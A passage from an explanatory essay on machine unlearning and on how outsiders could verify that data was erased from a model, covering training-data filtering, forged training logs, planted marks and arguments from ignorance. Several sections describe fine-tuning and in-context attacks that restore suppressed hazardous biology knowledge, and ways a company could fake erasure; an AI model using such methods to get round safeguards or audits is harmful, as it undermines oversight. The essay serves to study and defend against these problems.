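A finer division might be possible within a single network. Researchers have proposed memorisation sinks, which reserve certain neurons for each repeated text during training. The text's exact wording should collect in those neurons, so that the developer can later switch them off while the rest of the network keeps what it learned about language. The software would have to recognise a text each time it came up, which is easy for exact copies but harder for near-copies. Because the design doesn't guarantee that the information stays in the reserved neurons, it needs the same stress tests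 as edited models.

### Filtering before training

If the developer knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn, the simplest approach is to leave it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, using the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

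The filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of specialised terms from 24,453 relevant papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms, including many harmless ones.

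The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but scored no better than chance on the biology questions when they couldn't see the answer options. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but these are a poor measure of knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right.

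The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, and did so better than models whose developers had suppressed it after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. Any model can eventually learn from such text, so the test measures how much work an attacker would have to do.

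A second experiment reveals more about what was in the weights. The researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which don't teach the hazardous material. The suppressed models quickly recovered their knowledge of it, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models didn't improve, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

These filtered models also show how well a model can do from general knowledge alone, a comparison that most unlearning studies using WMDP lack. In this case, though, the filter also removed some harmless biology.

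Even after filtering, the models answered questions about the information well when the prompt contained the abstract of a relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text, made them much worse at this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the relevant text in the prompt.

### Absent data and absent ability

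Filtering had a much smaller effect on hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights could be downloaded. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

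Moonshot tested the effect with recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. As Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
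|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even without the data, the released model achieved 83% of the other version's improvement over Kimi K3.

The remaining ability has two possible explanations, and both are probably partly right. One is that the training data still included relevant material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier writes that the company removed the data from the middle and final stages of training. So anything K3 learned about hacking in its first stage could have remained. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material.

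The other explanation is that hacking draws on general skills. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, and a model trained on large amounts of ordinary code can learn this without any text about attacks. Moonshot had tried to remove such text from the training that produced the jump from 33.3% to 81%, so general training probably accounts for much of it. Training a model from scratch on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, would separate the two explanations.

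The two cases probably differ because the tests measured different things. Many of the biology questions ask for specific findings, such as which mutations appeared in an experiment. A model can't work these out from general principles, so taking the papers out of the training data also takes out the answers. Finding a flaw in a program is a skill, and a model can learn much of it from data that the developer wants to keep.

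A model may therefore have an ability even when the related data is absent, so the ability is weak evidence that the data remains. If Moonshot had promised only that the model hadn't trained on certain hacking manuals, a score of 81% wouldn't show that it had broken the promise. Deleting every manual, however, wouldn't have been enough to keep a promise that the model couldn't hack. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

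### Gaps in the guarantees

All of these methods require someone to decide which items count as the data to be removed or excluded. If a developer using SISA deletes an article from one shard, the system has still trained on any lightly edited versions in other shards. Differential privacy treats those versions as separate records, so its protection for their shared content weakens with each additional version. A keyword filter misses a document that discusses a forbidden subject in unusual terms.

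The same fact can reach the model through other people's data. Suppose a woman has her medical records removed from a model's training data, but her brother's records mention that she has a hereditary disease. Even perfect retraining without her records leaves her brother's description in the training data. Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal about that description if it appears in only one record, but the limit weakens as more relatives' records mention her disease. No privacy guarantee stops a model from learning that the disease runs in families, which may be enough for a good guess about her.

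A guarantee also covers only the steps included in its proof. VaultGemma, for instance, splits text into tokens with a vocabulary that Google built without differential privacy. The vocabulary probably reveals very little about anyone, but the stated ε doesn't account for it.

Finally, the guarantees apply to procedures, and the finished weights don't show which procedure produced them. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data may produce different weights, and that training on different data may produce the same weights. Their definition assumes an honest provider. If a programming error left out the noise, or the developer restarted a SISA model from a copy saved after the deleted record had entered training, the model could work normally and nobody would notice. To check the guarantee, someone outside the company would need evidence about the training itself.

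## Proving to an outsider that data was erased

Suppose a company tells a former user that it has removed her photographs from its model. She can query the new model, but she can't see the weights, the training data or what the company did to remove the photographs. A regulator may get to see more, but usually only afterwards. Neither has much reason to trust the company's word, because the company could avoid the cost of retraining and the risk of a worse model by secretly leaving the model unchanged.

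Testing the model's answers, for example with the membership tests described earlier, doesn't prove that the data was erased. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so a company can publish only the results that suit it. The answers also come from software that the company controls. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) describe in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* an attack that makes a model's answers pass such tests while its internal representations stay the same, with an average success rate of about 97%.

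Zhou and colleagues propose instead comparing the old and new models' internal representations of the deleted items and of similar items that the company kept. If unlearning affected the deleted items in particular, their representations should change differently from those of the kept items. But the check requires access to both models' internals, and as with the image classifiers described earlier, a change may only mean that unlearning damaged the model.

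### Different data, same weights

Even a regulator who has all of a model's weights may be unable to tell from them whether data was erased, because training on different data can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can happen. Each gradient step uses the average slope of the loss over a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average.

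A model with a single weight *w* learns to predict a number *x*, with a loss of ½(*w* − *x*)². The slope of the loss for each number is *w* − *x*. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. For the batch {2, 6}, the slopes are −2 and −6, which average −4, so the new weight is 0.4. For the batch {3, 5}, the slopes are −3 and −5, which also average −4, so the new weight is the same.

Suppose the person who supplied the 6 now asks the company to delete it. The company can leave the weight at 0.4 and correctly say that training on {3, 5} would have produced the same weight. The weight doesn't show which batch the company used, just as many different lists of salaries could produce the published average of the four salaries.

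The regulator could ask for a training log as well. Such a log contains snapshots of the weights, the batch used at each step, and the settings. The regulator reruns each step from the snapshot before it and checks that the result is close enough to the next one:

distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed weights ≤ ε

Researchers originally designed these logs to settle disputes about who owns a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a whole training history that leads to them. A company that wants to fake a deletion has a much easier task because it has the real log. It only has to replace the batches that contained the deleted item with others that cause nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

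Large batches make it easier, because averages over many examples vary less. If *b* is the batch size and σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary, then

Pr[a batch's update is more than ε from the average update] ≤ σ² / (*b* × ε²)

If σ is ten times ε, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Most batches then cause almost the same update, so one can replace another. To test this, Thudi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For a step that had used a certain picture, they tried many random batches without it and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000, the difference was only about 10⁻⁶.

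Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning shouldn't be defined by comparing weights, since a company could meet the definition by doing nothing. This goes too far if the definition compares probabilities, as the (ε, δ) standard does. Even if some sequence of other batches could have produced a model, honest retraining might be much less likely to produce it. A model that calls a particular cat a chair might conceivably arise without training on the mislabelled photograph, but hardly ever would. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose its batches to make the probabilities match too, but then the dispute is about how the company chose its batches, which the weights don't show. Their other conclusion, that an outsider can audit only the procedure, holds on either view.

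### How closely forged logs match

Whether a forged log would fool a regulator depends on how much difference the regulator tolerates between the logged results and a rerun of the calculation. A group led by Teodora Baluta argued that the regulator should tolerate none, because a computer that repeats the same calculation with the same software and hardware should get the same result. The group proved that the known forging methods can't produce an exact match.

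Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider zero too strict for general use. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the sum slightly, and graphics processors often choose the order as they go. They trained a digit-recognition network in batches of 100, reran its training steps, and measured the largest differences:

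| Processor used for checking | Ordinary settings | Fixed order of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as for training | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Different type | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

They then forged steps and compared the errors with this kind of noise. When they had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest noise in two number formats, and about 100 times the largest noise in bfloat16, a less precise format. A regulator who had measured the noise would notice this immediately.

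When only one example in a large batch needed replacing, the error ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the noise. It was large early in training and small when the model already predicted the example well, because such an example barely changes the weights. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some forgeries had errors no larger than the noise.

These exceptions matter because a typical deletion request concerns one person's record in a large batch. If the model went through the data many times, the company must forge a step in every pass, including the early ones, and a single bad match exposes the forgery. But a large language model may train on a document only once, which leaves one step to forge. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, so these results don't show how well forging would work on a model a thousand times larger.

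The regulator also has to choose the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, an honest company that used a different type of processor would fail. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ would let that company pass, but Thudi and colleagues reported errors of about that size for their forgeries.

Matching a training step exactly is harder than the example with {2, 6} and {3, 5} suggests, because a single weight gives the forger only one number to match. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network, a simple standard design, no two different labelled examples produce the same slopes. Infinitely many batches might match a given one if pixels could take any value, but the matches the researchers constructed weren't guaranteed to be valid pictures, and they suspect that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

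Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable substitutes are. For a fairly general class of models, the volume of data points that match a given example's slopes to within ε is at most

constant × ε^((*d* − *r*)/2)

where *d* is the number of values in each data point and *r* is the number of directions in which changing the data may hardly change the slopes. With *d* = 10 and *r* = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the limit 10,000 times smaller. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which Dixit and colleagues say an auditor could in principle detect.

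The result is weaker for realistic data than it sounds. The constant can grow so fast with *d* that, at a fixed tolerance, the limit is uninformative for data with very many values. The probability version of the result also assumes that the data is spread smoothly, whereas real collections contain many copies and near-copies. If a deleted photograph has a near-duplicate in the dataset, the company has a good substitute that doesn't look unusual.

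So forging a log is harder than the 2021 experiment suggested, and a careful regulator with the complete log would probably catch most known attempts. But these replies apply only when the regulator has the log, and someone who has only the weights still can't tell which data produced them.

### What a training log costs

To check a log, the regulator has to repeat the training, which requires all the training data. Suliman and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for large models trained on web data. Checking a random sample of steps takes less computation but would probably miss a small forgery. If a company forged one step out of 100,000, a regulator who reran 1% of the steps would have a 99% chance of missing it.

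Companies can make logs more trustworthy by signing them, which shows who issued a log and that nobody has altered it since. They can also publish a commitment to the log as training proceeds. A commitment is a short code computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but the company can't later pass off a different file as the original. After a deletion request, the company could no longer pretend that the item had never been in the first training run.

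Thudi and colleagues object that the company could still present a new log, supposedly from retraining, that reuses the old snapshots with different batches. One way to prevent this would be to require retraining from random starting weights that someone else picks after the request, because the old snapshots wouldn't fit those weights. The company would then have to do the retraining it may have wanted to avoid, though with a system built with SISA it would only have to retrain one part.

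### Marks that should disappear

Users can check for erasure themselves if they prepare before training. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of methods, including Athena from 2022, that rely on planted marks. A user adds a secret pattern to some of her pictures and gives them a label of her choice. The model learns to connect the pattern with the label. After requesting deletion, she sends the model new pictures with the pattern and sees whether it still gives that label.

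Suppose there are ten possible labels, and the model gives the chosen one 90% of the time if it trained on the marked pictures and 10% of the time if it didn't. She sends 20 pictures and concludes that her data is still in use if at least ten get the chosen label. If the answers are independent, she will be wrong less than once in 100,000 tests in either case. In practice the two rates won't be so clear, and Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, object that these methods lack a theory of when they work.

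A mark that survives is good evidence that the company didn't erase the data as it promised. Its disappearance is much weaker evidence of erasure, because the company may have removed only the link between the pattern and the label and kept everything else the model learned from the pictures. The company could also recognise the test and change the model's answers.

The method cannot help people whose data is already in a model, because the marks must be added before training. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises existing schemes because nearly all require changes to the data before training and most cover only a small, predefined set of samples. Developers may also have good reason to filter out such marks, since attackers use the same technique to sabotage models. As with the hidden strings described earlier, a large language model may show no sign of a mark that appeared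 only once in its training data, even before deletion.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing verification strategies into two types and presents ways for a dishonest company to get past both while keeping the information. One technique forges a log by replacing the deleted example with its nearest neighbour in the same category. Suliman and colleagues tested this technique and found that it matched about as well as the original forging method, so a regulator who has measured the noise should often be able to detect the forgery.

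### Proving that the procedure ran

Cryptography lets an outsider check a procedure without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A company could use one to show that it trained a model on a particular dataset while keeping both secret.

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' system, the company publishes commitments to the model, to a list of training records and to a list of deleted records. Every time it updates the model, it must prove that it ran the agreed training or unlearning procedure on the records in those lists. The proofs also ensure that records never leave the deletion list and that no record is on both lists. The user then gets a short proof that her record is on the deletion list, and therefore not among the training records, without seeing anyone else's data.

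This is much stronger evidence than a changed answer or a missing mark, but the models in the experiments were tiny. The largest had four hidden neurons, or about 50 weights, and was trained on 100 examples with ten values each. Proving that the training was correct took 24 minutes and 16 seconds on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, and checking the proof took nearly seven minutes. A language model with a billion parameters is about 20 million times the size of that network.

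Some unlearning methods take less time to prove than retraining. For a simple linear model, proving the removal of ten records took just under five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with gradient ascent. But with gradient ascent, the company proves only that it carried out the procedure, and the proof is valid even if the information is still in the weights.

Even a proof of retraining doesn't rule out forging. Wang and colleagues point out that a company could choose a batch that imitates the deleted item and then prove, truthfully, that it trained on that batch. Their system therefore makes the company choose batches using random numbers that it can't manipulate and that others can check. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, a company could otherwise choose from about 3 × 10²³ possible batches, but under this system it must use the 103 batches that the random numbers determine for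 each pass through the data.

Near-duplicates remain a problem because a random batch can contain one by chance. The system can flag examples whose effect on the weights is suspiciously similar to that of the deleted item, but it isn't clear whether it should remove them. A flagged photograph may belong to someone else who wants it to stay, and a malicious user could exploit automatic removal to get other people's data deleted.

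Wang and colleagues also used a very small network, with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Proving a single training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Research on larger models continues. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work on proofs of training for deep neural networks. *ZK-APEX* (2025) covers proofs for approximate unlearning, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem for language models.

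Secure hardware is an alternative to cryptographic proofs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran. This avoids most of the computation that a cryptographic proof needs, but the user has to trust the manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention limited memory, difficulties with calculations on graphics processors, and attacks that extract secrets from the protected area. A trusted regulator could do the checking for any of these methods, so that individual users wouldn't have to.

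### Copies, successors and the model in use

Even if a company proves that it retrained its model without a certain record, it may still have the old weights, snapshots saved during training or backups, because the proof covers only the new weights. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate and difficult problem. If the company published the old weights, other people may have copies that it can't recall. Wang and colleagues add that no protocol of this kind can stop a company with direct access to the data from secretly passing it on.

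A company could also add an erased record back. The system that Eisenhofer and colleagues built identifies each record by its owner as well as its content, so the company could add the same photograph under an invented user's name. A public register of all added data might reveal the duplicate, but another user may have honestly submitted the same picture. Users also have to keep checking, because a proof that the record is absent today doesn't cover later updates.

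Other models may have learned from the old one. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or use a model's output as training data. If the old model could recite a letter, its output may have contained parts of that letter, and a model trained on this output may have memorised them. The newer model's training records would list the generated text, not the letter, so a correct proof that the letter is absent from those records would not show that the model has memorised none of it.

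The model that the regulator checked may not be the one that answers users. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, explain that people who reach a model only through a company's servers can't tell which version they are getting. A company could have one model audited and keep running an older one, perhaps because the older one works better.

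If the weights are public, anyone can compute their code and compare it with the one in the audit. If they aren't, the company would have to attach proof to its answers that they came from the model it had committed to. Cryptographers have built such proofs for single stages, including training and producing answers. But in March 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked all the stages, from the original data to the answer a user receives.

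## What can be inferred when evidence is missing

Disputes about whether a trained model still holds a text often lack decisive evidence, because nobody has extracted the text or proved that it was erased. People on both sides then treat the lack of evidence for one conclusion as evidence for the opposite one. A developer may argue that the text is gone because nobody could extract it, and a critic may argue that it is still there because nobody has shown that the developer erased it.

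Logicians call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes that a claim is false because no evidence for it has been found. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this can be reasonable, although textbooks traditionally list it as a fallacy. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man is a Soviet spy, the investigators may tentatively conclude that he isn't one. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, adds that historians have searched tombstones and accounts of military campaigns without finding a Roman soldier who was decorated after his death, so the Romans probably didn't give posthumous decorations.

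These arguments work because a spy or a custom of this kind would probably have left traces that a thorough search would find. If a five-minute investigation of Bob found nothing, that would be almost no evidence that he isn't a spy. Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that one would expect to find evidence if the claim were true.

### "Nothing came out, so it is gone"

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed extraction should change someone's mind. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the weights encode a certain text. Let *c* be the catch rate, meaning the share of encoded texts that the test detects. If the test has no false positives, then

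Pr[still encoded, given a failed test] = *q*(1 − *c*) / (*q*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *q*)

Suppose *q* is 80%, so the weights encode 800 of 1,000 such texts. A test with a catch rate of 20% detects 160 of them and misses 640. It also finds nothing for the 200 texts that the weights don't encode, so 640 of the 840 undetected texts, or 76%, are still encoded. With a catch rate of 95%, the test misses only 40 encoded texts, so 40 of the 240 undetected texts, or 17%, are still encoded.

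| Catch rate | Chance that the text is still encoded after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

A catch rate of 20% is realistic. In the test of *The Da Vinci Code* described earlier, Cooper and colleagues could have recovered only about 18% of the memorised text word for word with 100,000 tries per passage.

Unlearning can lower the catch rate. A test that detects 95% of encoded texts in ordinary models may detect very few in a model trained to refuse. The developer should therefore measure the catch rate on a model that has undergone similar unlearning but is known to still hold the information. Deeb and Roger did something similar when they deliberately left birthdays in half of a network and checked that their relearning test could recover them.

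How much a negative result shows also depends on how likely the model was to have encoded the text in the first place. An ordinary article that appeared once in training might have a 5% chance of being encoded. If a test that detects 20% of encoded articles doesn't find it, that chance only falls to about 4%.

If the tests are independent, each failure to find the text is further evidence that it is absent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model still encodes the text, and each test has a 20% chance of detecting it if it does. After ten independent failures, the chance that the text is still encoded falls to 30%. But if the model refuses all ten requests for the same reason, the ten failures provide little more evidence than one.

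### Is a failed extraction evidence at all?

Cooper and colleagues write that failing to extract a sequence is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Their reasons are that models don't memorise all their training data and that no procedure extracts everything a model has memorised. Taken literally, their statement conflicts with the calculation above.

An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences gives a short proof of why. The probability before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a success and after a failure. In the example with the 20% catch rate, 16% of tests succeed and leave a probability of 100%, and 84% fail and leave 76%:

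0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 76% ≈ 80%

If a success would raise the probability, a failure must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

For the Wikipedia passages described earlier, failing the 50-token test barely changes the probability that a passage was in the training data. The test failed on nearly all the training passages and nearly all the controls, so a failure should lower an initial estimate of 50% only to 49.8%. It is reasonable to round that change to zero and call the failure "not evidence".

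A failed test is especially weak evidence about whether a text was in the training data, because a model can train on a text without memorising it. Suppose a model encodes a tenth of the texts it trains on, and a tester has a perfect test for encoding. A failed test then shows that the weights do not encode the text, but if the tester began with even odds that the text was in the training data, there is still a 47% chance that it was.

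The statement also fits the design of Cooper and colleagues' test, which limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorisation but doesn't estimate how often the tester misses it. Researchers generally accept more misses to get fewer false claims, which makes a failure to detect memorisation less informative. When nobody knows how often a test detects memorisation that is present, "no claim" is the right way to report a failure. The statement doesn't apply to every test, however. If the tester has measured a detection rate of 99%, a failure is strong evidence of absence from the weights.

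### No success in 3,000 tries

Often nobody knows the catch rate or has a good estimate of the probability before the test, but a series of failed tries still puts a limit on how often the procedure succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

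Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper is titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

If 3,000 tries produce no success, the true success rate could still be above zero, but its upper limit is 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no success in 3,000 tries.

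The meaning of the limit depends on what the tester sampled. If all 3,000 tries used one prompt to look for one passage, the limit applies to the chance of success per try with that prompt. A passage with a 0.01% chance per try would have a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tries, but it would almost certainly appear in 100,000. If the tester instead made one try on each of 3,000 randomly chosen passages, the limit applies to the share of passages that one such try would extract. In a collection of a billion passages, a limit of 0.1% would still allow up to a million to be extractable this way.

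The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of success, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Running greedy decoding 3,000 times on the same prompt amounts to one trial, because it normally gives the same answer each time. A sample of Wikipedia articles also can't set a limit for famous poems, which have far more copies in the training data. Even a random sample provides little information about one unusual item.

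The limit also applies only to the procedure the tester used. Using a longer prompt, training the model further, or rounding its weights to 4 bits makes it a different procedure with its own success rate. To get a limit on how many passages the weights *encode*, the tester must also divide the extraction limit by the catch rate, which is the share of encoded passages that the procedure extracts. With a catch rate of 20%, a 0.1% limit on extraction becomes a 0.5% limit on encoding.

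Finding no memorised text in a large sample does not rule out memorisation elsewhere in the training data. Google's researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages and found no memorised text. If those passages were a random sample, the same test would extract text from at most about three in a million across the training data. The training data contained nearly 13 billion sequences, so the test could still extract text from up to about 38,000 of them.

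### "Nobody has shown erasure, so it is still there"

The same calculation works for missing records of erasure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company erased a certain item, and that companies never record an erasure that didn't happen. Of 1,000 such cases, 300 are erasures and 700 are not. If companies document 90% of their erasures, only 30 erasures have no record, so the chance that an item with no record was erased is 30 out of 730, or 4%. If companies document only 10%, 270 erasures have no record, and the chance is 270 out of 970, or 28%, which is barely lower than the original 30%.

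A missing record suggests that nothing was erased only if someone outside the company would also have been likely to find the record. *The epistemology of absence based inference* discusses what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls epistemic coverage. Roughly, people have coverage on a subject if the source they rely on would give them evidence of most things that are true about it, and not of things that are false. A regulator who receives a company's complete deletion log may have coverage, but a member of the public who searches the company's website probably doesn't. If the company documents 90% of its erasures and publishes half of those records, and a searcher finds half of what it publishes, the searcher will learn of only 22.5% of erasures. If the searcher first put the chance of erasure at 30%, finding nothing should lower it to about 25%.

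The argument is even weaker if "shown" means "proved". The cryptographic proofs described in the previous section worked on networks with a few dozen weights, so one would expect no such proof for a large language model whether or not the company erased the item. If companies could prove 1% of their erasures, a missing proof would lower the chance of erasure from 30% to 29.8%.

Even strong evidence that nobody erased an item doesn't show that the model still holds it, because the model may never have memorised it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model memorised a letter during training and, independently, a 4% chance that the company has since erased it. The chance that nobody erased the letter is 96%, but the chance that it is still in the weights is 0.10 × 0.96, or 9.6%.

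### "No mechanism for forgetting, therefore retained"

According to a more general argument, meant to close this gap, the model must still retain the item because training changed the model in response to it and nobody built a mechanism for forgetting.

The argument is right about what happens after training, because weights in a file don't change by themselves. But during training, the weights are updated a great many times after the model sees an item in the first week. The argument also relies on the inference that there is no mechanism because nobody designed one, which is itself an argument from ignorance.

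Ordinary training can cause forgetting without anyone designing it to. Each training step lowers the loss on the current batch and can raise the loss on an earlier item. For a small step, the change is approximately

change in the item's loss ≈ −learning rate × sum over all weights of (item's slope × batch's slope)

In a model with two weights, if the item's slopes are 2 and 1 and the batch's slopes are −1 and 1, the products of the matching slopes add up to −2 + 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the batch raises the item's loss by about 0.01. Thousands of such steps can undo most of what the model learned about the item.

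In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the Pythia language models forget memorised text during training. They traced how the loss on memorised sequences changed and which parameters were responsible. For sequences with many copies in the data, conflict with the rest of training caused forgetting, and they give this as the reason the models need so many copies to memorise them. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorisation and forgetting. They contrast these sequences with rare ones that the models also memorised, so the result doesn't show that every kind of text fades in the same way.

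How strong the argument is depends on what "retain" means. If it means that an item still has some influence, the argument is strong, because there is no reason to expect later steps to cancel the item's effect exactly. Even then there are exceptions, such as the salary of 50 in the earlier example.

The argument is weaker if "retain" means that a membership test could detect the item, because an item's influence can remain but be smaller than the ordinary variation between documents. This was the case for most documents that appeared once in the OLMo experiment.

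Memorisation requires the weights to hold information about the particular item, and the lack of a designed forgetting mechanism gives no reason to think that they ever did. A model may have learned only general patterns from an ordinary weather report, or it may have memorised an item and lost it again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* found cycles of forgetting and new memorisation throughout training, including near the end. The case for retention is stronger for a text with thousands of copies, but the evidence is then mainly the repetition, and the lack of a forgetting mechanism adds little.

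The argument is very weak when applied to word-for-word reproduction of a text seen once. Most such texts never become extractable, so a forgetting mechanism usually has nothing to remove.

Dilution is a counterexample to the general form of the argument, which assumes that whatever goes into a model stays equally accessible. Nobody designed the Hubble models to forget, yet Wei and colleagues found that the models retained less of the planted items when trained on more other text, and retained nothing detectable of items planted only in the first quarter of training. The timing result also rests partly on missing evidence, since the tests might have missed something. But the same tests detected items planted late, so they would probably have detected the early ones if the models had retained them equally well.

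A developer also cannot assume that further training will remove a text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared a model called Comma with DFM Decoder, which was made by training Comma further on a mixture that was one-third text from Comma's original dataset. When prompted with the beginnings of documents from that dataset, Comma produced a matching run of at least 50 tokens in 13.6% of its outputs, and DFM Decoder did so in 11.4%. With an English cue word, the gap was larger, with rates of 10.9% for Comma and 6.5% for DFM Decoder. Forgetting was modest in both cases, perhaps because the mixture still contained some of the old data.

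### How a shift in meaning strengthens the argument

The argument looks stronger than it is when "retain" changes its meaning halfway through. For example:

- Training on the letter changed the weights, and nothing has reversed that change, so the model retains the letter.
- If a model retains a letter, someone can get the letter out of it.
- Therefore someone can get this letter out of the model.

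The first line is plausible if "retains" means that the letter influenced the model. The second is plausible only if "retains" means that the model has memorised the letter in an extractable form. No single meaning makes both lines plausible, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Developers can make the opposite mistake. They might argue that because the model can't reproduce the letter, it doesn't retain the letter, and there is nothing left to erase. This treats a failure to extract the letter as proof that the letter no longer influences the model. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a reason for caution. Image classifiers can get an example wrong after learning it, which looks like forgetting, but membership tests may still detect such examples more easily than typical ones.

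A simple way to check an argument about retention is to replace "retain" with its definition every time it appears. For example, "The letter influenced the weights, so someone can extract it" is clearly missing a step between influence and extraction.

### What is probable and who has to prove it

Acting as if a text were still in a model can be sensible even when the text is probably gone. Walton describes a pilot who had no evidence of further turbulence but told the passengers to fasten their seat belts anyway. A needless announcement would be a minor nuisance, whereas unexpected turbulence could injure someone. In another of Walton's examples, a man picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and handles it as if it were.

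Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that a reason to act cautiously is different from a reason to believe something. The man with the gun should infer only that it *might* be loaded. Similarly, it is prudent not to bet everything one owns on black at roulette, but that is no reason to believe black will lose.

The difference is easy to see in a decision about releasing a model. Let *p* be the probability that a text is still encoded, *H* the expected harm of releasing the model without precautions if it is, and *C* the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the precautions would prevent the harm, and their cost matters only when they were unnecessary, they are worthwhile when

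*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times the cost, the threshold is 10%. After the test with the 95% catch rate finds nothing, the chance that the text is still encoded is 17%, so the developer should take precautions even though the text is probably gone. If the harm and the cost were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the same evidence would justify releasing the model without precautions.

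Walton goes further and argues that the burden of proof should tip the pilot's decision towards safety, even if weighing the possible harms by their probabilities would favour no announcement. This is hard to justify unless that weighing has left out some of the harm.

A burden of proof also determines who loses if the evidence stays missing. In another of Walton's examples, a woman claims compensation from a dry cleaner for a lost dress. She has lost her receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because she had to prove that she had left the dress there. If the cleaner had been required to prove that she never brought it in, the same lack of evidence could have decided the case in her favor, even though the chance that she had left it there would have been the same.

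In a dispute about erasure, each side would like the other to bear the burden of proof. A company can tell a former user to accept that her photographs are gone unless she can extract them, and she can reply that they are still there unless the company proves otherwise. Neither demand is evidence about what the model's weights contain. Hinton notes that when the philosopher John Locke described the argument from ignorance in 1690, he meant a similar tactic, demanding that an opponent either accept one's proof or offer a better one.

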